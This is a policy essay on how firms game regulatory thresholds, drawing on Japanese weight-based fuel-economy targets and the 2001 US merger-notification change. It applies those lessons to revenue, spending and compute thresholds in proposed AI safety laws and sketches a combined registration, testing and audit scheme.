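Disputed user counts make it hard to measure how much the EU's user thresholds changed platforms' behaviour. Two older rules offer much better data because governments changed their thresholds, so researchers could compare firms' behaviour before and after. Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and carmakers responded by making some cars heavier. The United States requires firms to report large mergers in advance. After Congress raised the size threshold for reporting, mergers between competitors increased.

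### Heavier cars, easier targets

Japan has based its fuel-economy targets on vehicle weight since 1979. Under the standards for cars sold from 2001 to 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car weighing 1,510 kg and 10.5 for one weighing 1,520 kg. The average fuel economy of all the cars a company sold had to reach the average of their targets, so moving one model into a heavier class made it easier for the whole company to comply.

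These classes existed because a large car can match a small one's fuel economy only at great expense, so a single target would ask a lot of makers of large cars and little or nothing of makers of small ones. Economists call a rule attribute-based when it aims to change one characteristic (here, fuel economy) but its strictness depends on a second (weight). Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, point out that laws exempting small firms work the same way, with firm size as the second characteristic.

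Ito and Sallee studied government data on every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They counted the models in each 10 kg band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands where a new class began. The curve estimates how many models would have had each weight without the classes. The extra models at the start of a class must have come from lighter weights, because a carmaker gains only by adding weight. Ito and Sallee therefore added the same number back to the class just below and fitted the curve again.

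| Weight where a class began | Target just below and at that weight (km per litre) | Models at that weight, compared with the number expected | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 and 16 | 2.4 times | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16 and 13 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

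Japanese carmakers clustered their models at the bottom of each heavier class because the easier target began there, whereas French employers had clustered just below 50 workers. About 10% of the Japanese models had gained weight, by an average of 110 kg, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. The true gain may be larger, since Ito and Sallee assumed that no car moved up more than one class.

Two further findings make it hard to attribute the pattern to buyers' tastes. First, when the government introduced new, narrower weight classes, the clusters of car models moved to the new boundaries. Second, in 2009 the government began paying buyers about $1,000 if a model met the new target for its weight, and most ordinary cars that qualified had become both heavier and more efficient. Very small cars, known as kei cars, faced almost the same target whatever they weighed, and most of those that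 qualified had become slightly lighter.

The response is striking because a company that missed its target was fined at most one million yen, or about $10,000. Konishi and Managi suggest in *Do Regulatory Loopholes Distort Technical Change?* that carmakers feared damaging their reputations and losing sales to public bodies.

### What the extra weight cost

A heavier car protects its occupants but is more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee used an estimate that each additional 1,000 pounds raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points over its lifetime. They valued a life at $9.3 million, so 110 kg (242 pounds) costs

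0.242 × 0.0009 × $9,300,000 ≈ $2,026 per car.

If a tenth of the five million cars sold in Japan each year are affected, the total is roughly $1 billion a year. An earlier draft by Ito and Sallee put it at $700 million. The calculation assumes that the heavier models sell as well as the others, because the data count models rather than sales.

They also used the redesigns of 675 models to estimate the cost of changing a car's weight and fuel economy, then simulated three rules that would cut average fuel use by the same amount, about 10%. A weight-based target for every car cost $1,843 per car, of which $524 came from added weight. A single target for every car cost $3,590, but only $731 if makers of efficient cars could sell credits to the rest. A second version of the model roughly doubled all three costs but left their order the same. According to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers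 to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), the weight-based rule cost twice as much as the single target with trading in the final paper. These simulations ignore competition between carmakers and assume that no models enter or leave the market.

Konishi and Managi found that weight-based targets can also slow technical progress, an effect the simulations miss. Using data on cars launched between 2004 and 2012, they confirmed that carmakers added more weight where the target fell more steeply with weight. Fuel economy, adjusted for the extra weight, also improved more slowly in those classes. The largest effect they report, 19 percentage points, is about a third of the technical progress that Japanese cars made over those eight years. A carmaker that can meet its target by adding weight has less reason to invest in a better engine.

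Carmakers gained most directly, because adding weight was cheaper than saving fuel. They may have passed some of the saving on to buyers. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that EU buyers benefited when carmakers gamed their emission ratings, because lower costs led to lower prices. The added weight put people outside the car in more danger. The Japanese studies give no evidence that established carmakers used the weight classes to keep out new ones.

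Japan has since replaced the weight classes with a smooth curve for 2030, according to ICCT's *Japan 2030 Fuel Economy Standards* (2019). At around 1,500 kg, an extra 10 kg now lowers the target by about 0.08 kilometres per litre, whereas crossing the old boundary at 1,520 kg lowered it by 2.5. Carmakers therefore no longer have a reason to aim for an exact weight. But an extra 110 kg still lowers the target by about 4%, so they still have a reason to add weight up to 2,759 kg, above which the curve is flat.

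### The merger line and its 2001 increase

American law forbids mergers that substantially reduce competition, whatever their size. Before 1976, firms could merge without notice and leave the government to undo the deal later. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes how the government spent 17 years fighting a gas company's purchase of its only potential rival. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required firms to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a merger and wait while officials reviewed it.

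The Act exempted small deals because legislators thought only very large mergers could do much harm. In February 2001 the main threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. The increase had a large effect, although most of it only made up for inflation, because consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976. Neither Wollmann nor Stapp suggests that firms lobbied for it so they could buy rivals without notifying regulators.

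*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compares deals that the change newly exempted with larger ones that firms still had to report. Its online appendix (Wollmann 2018) gives the yearly averages.

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Larger deals: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
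| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |

The agencies could still investigate an exempt deal, but they rarely learned of one in time.

It was harder to tell whether firms had changed their behaviour, because mergers of all sizes became less common after the boom of the late 1990s. Wollmann therefore also compared mergers between competitors (firms in the same industry) with other mergers. Among newly exempt deals, the two followed similar trends before 2001 and then diverged. Among larger deals, they did not diverge. He estimated that the higher threshold led to about 324 additional mergers between competitors each year. The estimate fell to 235 when he left out deals above $150 million, and to 241 when he left out software companies.

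Before the change, the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year, though they made other firms restructure their deals. Firms therefore probably would not have attempted most of the 324 deals if they had expected a review.

### Did the extra mergers do harm?

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects that Wollmann did not show that these mergers hurt anyone, which Wollmann acknowledged. Industry codes are also much broader than real markets, so two funeral homes a thousand miles apart share a code but do not compete. And a higher threshold might have encouraged harmless deals by sparing firms the expense and uncertainty of a review. The $45,000 filing fee for deals of this size cannot explain the pattern, since it applied to all mergers. But competitors could expect more questions than other firms even about a harmless deal, so avoiding those questions would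 produce the same pattern.

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* answers much of this by studying dialysis clinics. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they choose a clinic nearby, which makes it much easier to see which clinics compete. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, only half of which firms had to report. When a reportable purchase would have left a town with very little competition, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in close to 90% of cases. For exempt purchases, the rate was near zero, even when they created a monopoly.

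Patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86% after exempt purchases that sharply reduced local competition, and the share hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimated that requiring notice of every dialysis merger over the period would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The comparison leaves out the firms' own costs, and the benefit estimate depends on a model and on the value placed on a year of life. Dialysis may also be an extreme case, because Medicare sets most prices and clinics compete mainly on quality. But these results are direct evidence of the harm that the 2019 paper could not show.

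The exemption helped large firms because it depended mostly on the size of the purchase. A clinic might be worth $3 million to $5 million, and for most of the period a national chain could buy a rival with a dozen or more clinics without telling the FTC. Sellers also gained, because they could sell quickly and avoid a review. The exemption was meant to spare small deals the paperwork, but it made it easier for a dominant company to buy its small competitors one after another, much as banks near a size threshold grew through acquisitions.

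### Deals that nobody announced

The 2019 paper probably missed many of these mergers because it excluded deals with undisclosed prices, about 60% of the total. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that after 2001 undisclosed-price deals became nearly 50% more common relative to deals with published prices, and that a growing share of them were mergers between competitors. Announcing the price of an exempt deal can alert the authorities, so some firms apparently withheld prices on purpose.

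In Wollmann's data, deals do not cluster just below $50 million. The Act forbids firms to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification, and many firms agree on round numbers (293 deals were worth exactly $50 million). But Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that some buyers do shape the terms of a deal to stay below the threshold (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). What the threshold counts also matters. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions, which revealed more than 1,000 that they had not reported. Many would have been reportable if the threshold had counted debt and deferred payments.

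Other evidence is broadly consistent with this. ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023) reports signs of similar consolidation in many of the countries that relaxed their notification rules. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a study of the two decades after the American change, also finds a shift towards deals within the same industry and towards repeat buyers. But it finds very different patterns in manufacturing and services, so the dialysis results may not hold in other industries.

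### How AI developers could respond

No documented case shows an AI developer adjusting its revenue to stay below a safety law's threshold, so the parallel with Japanese cars is an inference. In California's SB 53, legislators care about how dangerous a model is, but the strictness of the rule also depends on the developer's revenue. Suppose a developer expects $520 million in revenue this year, just over the $500 million line, and the heavier duties would cost it $5 million, the illustrative figure used earlier. If it turned away slightly more than $20 million in sales at a 20% profit margin, it would lose about $4 million in profit and save the $5 million, without making its models any less dangerous. Postponing the sales until January would cost even less.

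This trick would probably gain a fast-growing company only one year, and investors would dislike it. Developers value revenue more than carmakers value weight, so the response should be smaller than in Japan. The July FRONTIER Act's three-year totals and affiliate rules would make the trick even harder. Tradable credits, the cheapest solution for cars, would not work here because one developer's extra caution does not make another's dangerous model safe.

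Licensing offers a way around merger review. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it. In the United States, even an ordinary purchase of a start-up may not have to be reported. The general reporting threshold is now $134 million, but in 2022 it could be as high as $404 million for companies whose assets were mostly intellectual property, as is true of many AI developers that rent their chips.

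A similar arrangement could weaken an AI safety law, though this is also an inference. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a developer that Google bought would count Google's revenue as its own. If Google instead paid for an exclusive licence, the developer's revenue could stay below $500 million. The developer would then remain in the lighter tier, which does not require a published safety framework, while Google sold its model to millions of people. Google could argue that its own framework covers only the models it trains. Google would save little on compliance, because it needs a framework for its own models anyway. Its stronger motive would probably be to take over a rival's best product without a merger review.

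## What the cases share and which designs hold up

So far nobody has caught an AI developer using a licensing deal to stay below a safety law's revenue threshold. But banks, carmakers and Nvidia have adjusted their size or products to fit a legal threshold. The table rates the evidence for each of the five routes of manipulation in each of the nine cases. "Documented" means firms used the route and got what they wanted, often openly and lawfully. "Alleged" means someone has accused a firm, or the facts look suspicious but have another plausible explanation. "Absent" means no good evidence has emerged.

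| Case | Placing the line | Choosing the measure | Measuring oneself | Redesigning | Controlling later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Drift of fixed compute lines | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US order and state laws | Documented | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Documented |
| 2026 bills in Congress | Alleged | Absent | Absent | Absent | Alleged |
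| Developers' own frameworks | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Absent | Documented |
| Chip export controls | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented | Documented |
| Bank size lines | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented | Documented |
| EU platform laws | Absent | Absent | Alleged | Documented | Absent |
| Japanese cars and US mergers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented | Absent |

Redesign appears in all four cases that don't concern AI models and in none of the five that do. This is partly because the AI laws are young and the leading developers are so far above the thresholds that staying below them isn't realistic. But outsiders would also struggle to notice redesign if it happened. Anyone can look up a chip's speed or a car's weight, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the rules it compares all rely on developers' self-reported compute figures.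 No authority has an independent technical way to check those figures or to find training runs that a developer left out. "Absent" in the AI rows is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. Researchers caught the French employers who undercounted their workers only because payroll records gave them a second source.

Where firms influenced later changes, they mostly pushed for lighter rules. SVB asked for a higher bank threshold, and opponents of California's SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. But Anthropic's rewording of its biology threshold made the test stricter in one respect, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois.

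The evidence that incumbents use thresholds to keep entrants out is much weaker. Meta, Google and Microsoft opposed SB 1047, and Microsoft and Oracle opposed a chip rule even though it would have favoured them over foreign rivals. Entrants and smaller firms did lose ground in several cases, but usually because a threshold was badly set or out of date, so a legislature that guards only against scheming by incumbents would miss most of these cases. For example, the EU's fixed threshold came to cover Mistral, and the American merger exemption let dialysis chains buy their competitors unnoticed.

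### Four developers under three laws

Suppose four developers each have a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and testers rate all four models equally dangerous.

- **The incumbent** has $20 billion in yearly revenue, has spent $15 billion on AI in three years and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- **The new lab** has no revenue, has spent $2 billion in three years and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
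- **The distiller** is a small firm that trained its model on the outputs of a much stronger one, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **The fine-tuner** took an open model that had needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP and trained it further with 10^23 FLOP.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Heavier duties | All duties | Top tier, with a licensed verifier |
| New lab | Heavier duties once it offers the model in the EU | Lighter tier | Lightest tier |
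| Distiller | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | None | None |
| Fine-tuner | None, unless the Commission finds a significant change | None | Unclear; lightest tier at most |

The two American texts cover developers based on compute, not on how dangerous their models are, and how much a covered developer must do depends on money. The EU also starts with compute, but the European Commission can consider capability when it designates a model or accepts a rebuttal. The new lab can't escape the EU's rules by giving its model away, because the Commission counts a free release as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity.

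The new lab fares best in the United States. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the July bill for closing what it calls the "Ilya loophole", which exempted rich labs without revenue from every duty in the June draft. The bill closes it only partly, since a lab with no revenue still needs no safety framework or audit. The same commentary notes that only a licensed verifier must alert the government to an imminent catastrophe, and that only about five companies would have to hire one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the new lab's model, but nobody at the lab would be required to warn the government of such a danger.

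The distiller's position in the EU depends on how it made its training data. Say its model has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The stronger model uses 100 billion parameters to generate each token, at two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes another 2 × (1 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU counts both, for a total of 5 × 10^24. If the firm had kept only one in five of the stronger model's outputs, generating the data would have taken 10^25 FLOP and the total would have been 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU's 10^25 threshold. A firm that selects its data more carefully can therefore face heavier duties, even though the EU ignores the far larger amount of compute used to train the stronger model. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train reward models for reinforcement learning.

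California's legislators knew that their law would not cover firms like the distiller. The law's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, state that models from smaller companies may later pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The July bill is unclear about whether it covers the fine-tuner. It counts the original training run towards a modified model's total, but unlike SB 53 it doesn't clearly require the company itself to have used that much compute. A court could put the fine-tuner in the lightest tier for adding one part in 2,000 of the compute, or decide that it never trained a frontier model.

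### What each design closes and opens

None of the designs below stops firms from lobbying over the first number, because a legislature has to choose one somehow.

| Design | Routes it narrows | New opening | Cost to entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then capability tests | Choosing the measure | Weak or manipulated tests | Delay for those above the filter |
| Spending instead of revenue | Redesigning | Dividing shared costs | Falls on rich labs without sales |
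| Affiliates and modifications counted together | Redesigning | Deals that avoid formal control | Can burden start-ups with large investors |
| Rebuttal with designation | Redesigning; choosing the measure | Private lobbying over named firms | Evidence and legal fees |
| Two-way updates on a schedule, with reasons | Controlling later changes | A regular date for lobbying | Some uncertainty |
| Relative threshold | Controlling later changes | Leaders' training choices move the line | Low while they stay well behind |
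| Duties that rise gradually | Redesigning | Bargaining over every step | Low at first |
| Outside measurement | Measuring oneself | Lenient evaluators | Fees and delay |
| Publicly funded evaluations | Measuring oneself, if outsiders run the tests | Pressure on the budget | Lowest |

### A compute filter followed by tests

Chayes and colleagues describe a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A two-stage rule compromises less, because compute only determines who is tested. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a filter puts little burden on industry, because only a few companies can train frontier models and they do so once or twice a year. That holds only if the threshold rises, as the paper intends, since Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25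 FLOP in 2026 alone.

It is harder to decide what should happen when a model fails a test. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer may not release a model without approval, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited the standard book on capture, has studied this kind of rule in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. It works for drugs because the regulator can identify the molecule, can see that the trials took place, and mostly knows which harms to look for. Liver damage, for instance, has established measurements. An AI model is harder to define as a product, and nobody has a comparable list of its possible harms.

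Carpenter and Ezell also suspect, though they say it is unproven, that approval regulation depends partly on an industry having few firms, since a regulator can observe only so many. Drug companies have a further reason to behave well because the same regulator will review their next product, and a good reputation can speed up approval. An incumbent AI developer with a new model every few months could build that kind of reputation, but an entrant with its first model would have none. Approval may therefore favor incumbents more than any other design does, even though it may also protect the public best.

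A single threshold can also miss a specialised model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a system could qualify for auditing by meeting any one of several thresholds, such as one for general capability and others for particular dangers. A small model built for designing viruses could then qualify through the biology threshold. This avoids the mistake in the 2022 chip rule, which applied only to chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia escaped it by failing just one.

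### Spending, affiliates and modifications

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that tying coverage to large research investments would spare smaller innovators (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Spending is also the only one of the two money measures that covers the new lab. Its main weakness is that research shares costs with other work. In a draft statute, Dean Ball tries to limit this problem by counting only spending that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, but the word "predominantly" could create a notch of its own. A company that uses a $1 billion data centre 51% for research might have to count the full cost, while at 49% it might count none. Moving a few customers onto the machines could therefore remove $1 billion from the company's total.

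Ball's draft treats two companies as affiliates if one holds at least 25% of the other's votes, can appoint most of its board or "otherwise" has a controlling influence. This is much harder to evade than the July bill's definition, which seems to leave out a directly owned subsidiary. The last condition might even cover Google if it controlled a start-up through an exclusive licence without owning shares.

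But a broad definition can hurt the start-ups it is meant to spare. If the incumbent with $20 billion in revenue buys 30% of a start-up with $10 million, a broad definition counts their revenue together, as $20.01 billion. Under SB 53's thresholds, the start-up would then have to meet every duty as soon as it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Start-ups need rich investors, and many of those in AI are incumbents. A fairer rule would count the investor's revenue but make the investor pay for compliance.

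Counting modifications together with the original model has the opposite problem, because it would cover thousands of firms that have barely changed an open model. The EU limits the burden by placing no provider duties on most modifiers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The few that exceed the one-third limit need only document their own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, a modifier that counts as a provider also takes on the heavier duties.

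### Discretion and lobbying

The distiller's model is below any plausible compute threshold, so only a regulator with discretion can cover it. But companies also lobby officials who can make exceptions. The US government banned Nvidia's H20 by letter and reversed itself three months later, soon after Jensen Huang met the president. In Europe, Google urged the Commission to designate Apple's iMessage.

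Exemptions would be easier to check if regulators published their reasons for granting them. In the EU, a provider that tries to rebut the presumption of systemic risk has a right to be heard before the Commission rejects its case, and to receive the reasons for the decision. The procedure doesn't require the Commission to tell rivals or safety groups why it exempted a model. A public summary without the trade secrets would show whether the Commission treats similar companies alike. It would also let entrants learn from earlier cases instead of paying lawyers to guess what the Commission wants.

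Updating the threshold raises the same conflict on a larger scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators need the power to revise thresholds quickly as algorithms improve. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes changing the July bill so that the government can lower the compute threshold but not raise it. This would fix the bill's worst fault, but the government could then never raise the threshold, even if it came to cover many harmless models.

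The power to raise or lower a threshold is safer if each change is small. If a regulator could change the figure by at most a factor of three each year, one successful lobbying campaign could raise a threshold of 10^25 to at most 3 × 10^25. Congress raised the main bank threshold fivefold in one law. This limit would have spread the increase over two reviews, with time to see the effects of the first increase before the second. The drawback is that a threefold limit couldn't keep up with tenfold progress in a year, so the regulator would have to rely on designation until the threshold caught up.

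California has a sensible list of questions for such reviews, although its Department of Technology can only advise. The department must consider how simple the rule is, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### Exemptions for small developers

Exempting a harmless model from paperwork does little harm, but the distiller's model is as dangerous as the incumbent's. If proper safeguards cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.05% of the incumbent's revenue but half that of a firm with $20 million in sales. Exempting the small firm keeps it in business but leaves the weapon risk in place, and no threshold can avoid that tradeoff.

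The small firm could instead run its model on the servers of a company that already has good security. This would probably be cheaper, but most companies with such servers are cloud providers that also sell AI, so the firm would depend on a rival. A public subsidy for security would avoid this dependence at the taxpayer's expense. If neither option is available, the firm should not release the model, even though the public would lose the benefit of another competitor.

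### When leaders move the line

Suppose a relative threshold covers every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If the incumbent's model is the largest, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and the new lab's model is well above it. If the incumbent then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and no longer covers the new lab, though its own model hasn't changed. If the incumbent instead improves its models through longer reasoning and never trains a larger one, the threshold stays at 5 × 10^25 and covers more and more entrants.

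Leaders are unlikely to do this on purpose. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP costs about $7 billion, far more than any plausible saving on compliance. But ordinary business decisions would still move the safety threshold for reasons unrelated to safety. Using the median of the five largest developers' biggest runs would reduce the influence of any one company, though the regulator would still have to know how much compute each run used, which developers often keep secret.

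The EU's one-third rule for modified models is also a relative threshold. The Commission argues that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat developers unequally. But if the original model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a developer can modify it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold for a model trained from scratch, and still be under the indicative one-third limit.

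### Duties that rise gradually

Duties that increase gradually above a threshold remove the incentive to stay just below it. Suppose SB 53's heavier duties cost 1% of revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $5 million at $1 billion. The developer in the earlier example, which expected $520 million in revenue, would spend only $200,000 on these duties, so it would no longer gain by giving up $4 million in profit to stay below the threshold.

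A gradual rule suits audits, since an auditor can spend ten days or a hundred at a company, but not incident reports, since a developer either reports that it has lost control of a model or doesn't. Japan's smooth fuel-economy curve also shows that firms still move in the wrong direction under a gradual rule if the reward is large enough.

### Who measures and who pays

On 3 December 2026, the White House's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for outside checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It gives the companies about four weeks, whereas the Assembly Committee on Privacy and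 Consumer Protection had delayed SB 53's audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, before legislators dropped them altogether. The European Commission is also cautious, and expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first.

The July FRONTIER Act has some good protections against evaluators favoring the developers they assess. A licensed verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have it softened first. The verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. However, the developer still chooses and pays its verifier.

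Public funding would end that dependence and spare entrants the expense. California's law already includes plans for a public cloud called CalCompute, but the California Legislature describes its purpose as research, not testing. A publicly funded laboratory would in turn depend on politicians for its budget.

### One scheme with numbers

The following scheme combines several of these designs. It is an illustration, and its figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

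1. **Registration:** A developer registers a model if it meets any one of three conditions. Training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the company and its affiliates spend more than $300 million a year on AI development, or the developer distilled or modified a registered model using more than 10^24 FLOP.
2. **Testing:** A public laboratory tests each registered model within 30 days, free of charge if the developer spends less than $300 million a year. Until the result arrives, the developer may offer the model from its own servers with safeguards on, but may not publish it for download.
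3. **Safeguards:** Every model that reaches the laboratory's published danger level needs the same safeguards, whoever built it.
4. **Audits:** A company receives one day of outside audit a year for every $10 million it spends on AI above $300 million, up to 250 days.
5. **Changes:** The regulator can bring any model into scope or release it, and must publish its reasons within 30 days. Once a year it can move each figure up or down by at most a factor of three, after publishing its reasons and a list of the companies it met.

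| Developer | Registers the model? | Audit days a year | Needs safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, spending $5 billion a year | Yes | 250 | Yes |
| New lab, spending $667 million a year | Yes | About 37 | Yes |
| Distiller | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Fine-tuner | No | 0 | Only if the regulator designates the model |

Danger now determines the safeguards for three of the four, and spending affects only the audits. At $5,000 a day, the new lab's audit costs about $185,000 and the incumbent's costs $1.25 million. A company that hides $10 million of spending shortens its audit by one day, which saves it $5,000, so it has little reason to hide the spending.

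A fine-tuner still escapes the scheme unless the regulator notices it, because the laboratory would be overwhelmed if every modification had to be registered. The scheme could narrow this gap by requiring the developer of an open model to modify a copy and test it before publishing the model. A modification of 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, which costs $140,000 at $2 an hour. The test would catch dangers that appear after cheap further training, though it would not reveal everything others might do with the model.

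If 200 models register in a year, automated tests at $20,000 each would cost $4 million. Human trials for the 20 most worrying models, at the earlier estimate of $380,000 each, would add $7.6 million. A levy of 0.03% on each developer's yearly AI spending above $300 million would raise about $14.6 million if five developers spent $10 billion each. Because a formula sets the levy, paying it would not give developers a say in the tests.

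The strongest objection is that companies could manipulate the danger level instead of the compute figure, and this would be harder to see. The laboratory would hire from the same small group of experts as the companies, and the most experienced companies would advise it. Those companies could recommend a level just above their own models, or one that only they knew how to stay below. The laboratory would also have to finish assessing a model every 1.25 working days. If it fell behind, a developer whose whole business was open models would have nothing to sell, while an incumbent could keep serving customers from its own servers.

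Much of this is true, but it applies more strongly to present arrangements, in which companies write their own danger levels and run most of the tests. A public laboratory could keep some of its tests secret and have a foreign institute repeat a sample, which would make a convenient result easier to detect. The laboratory could automate most of its testing, since an attack on the UK institute's hardest network cost only $168. This reply is weakest for biology, where even honest experts can't say what result should count as dangerous. The laboratory would have to treat doubtful models in that field as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and some small firms would pay for safeguards their models didn't need.
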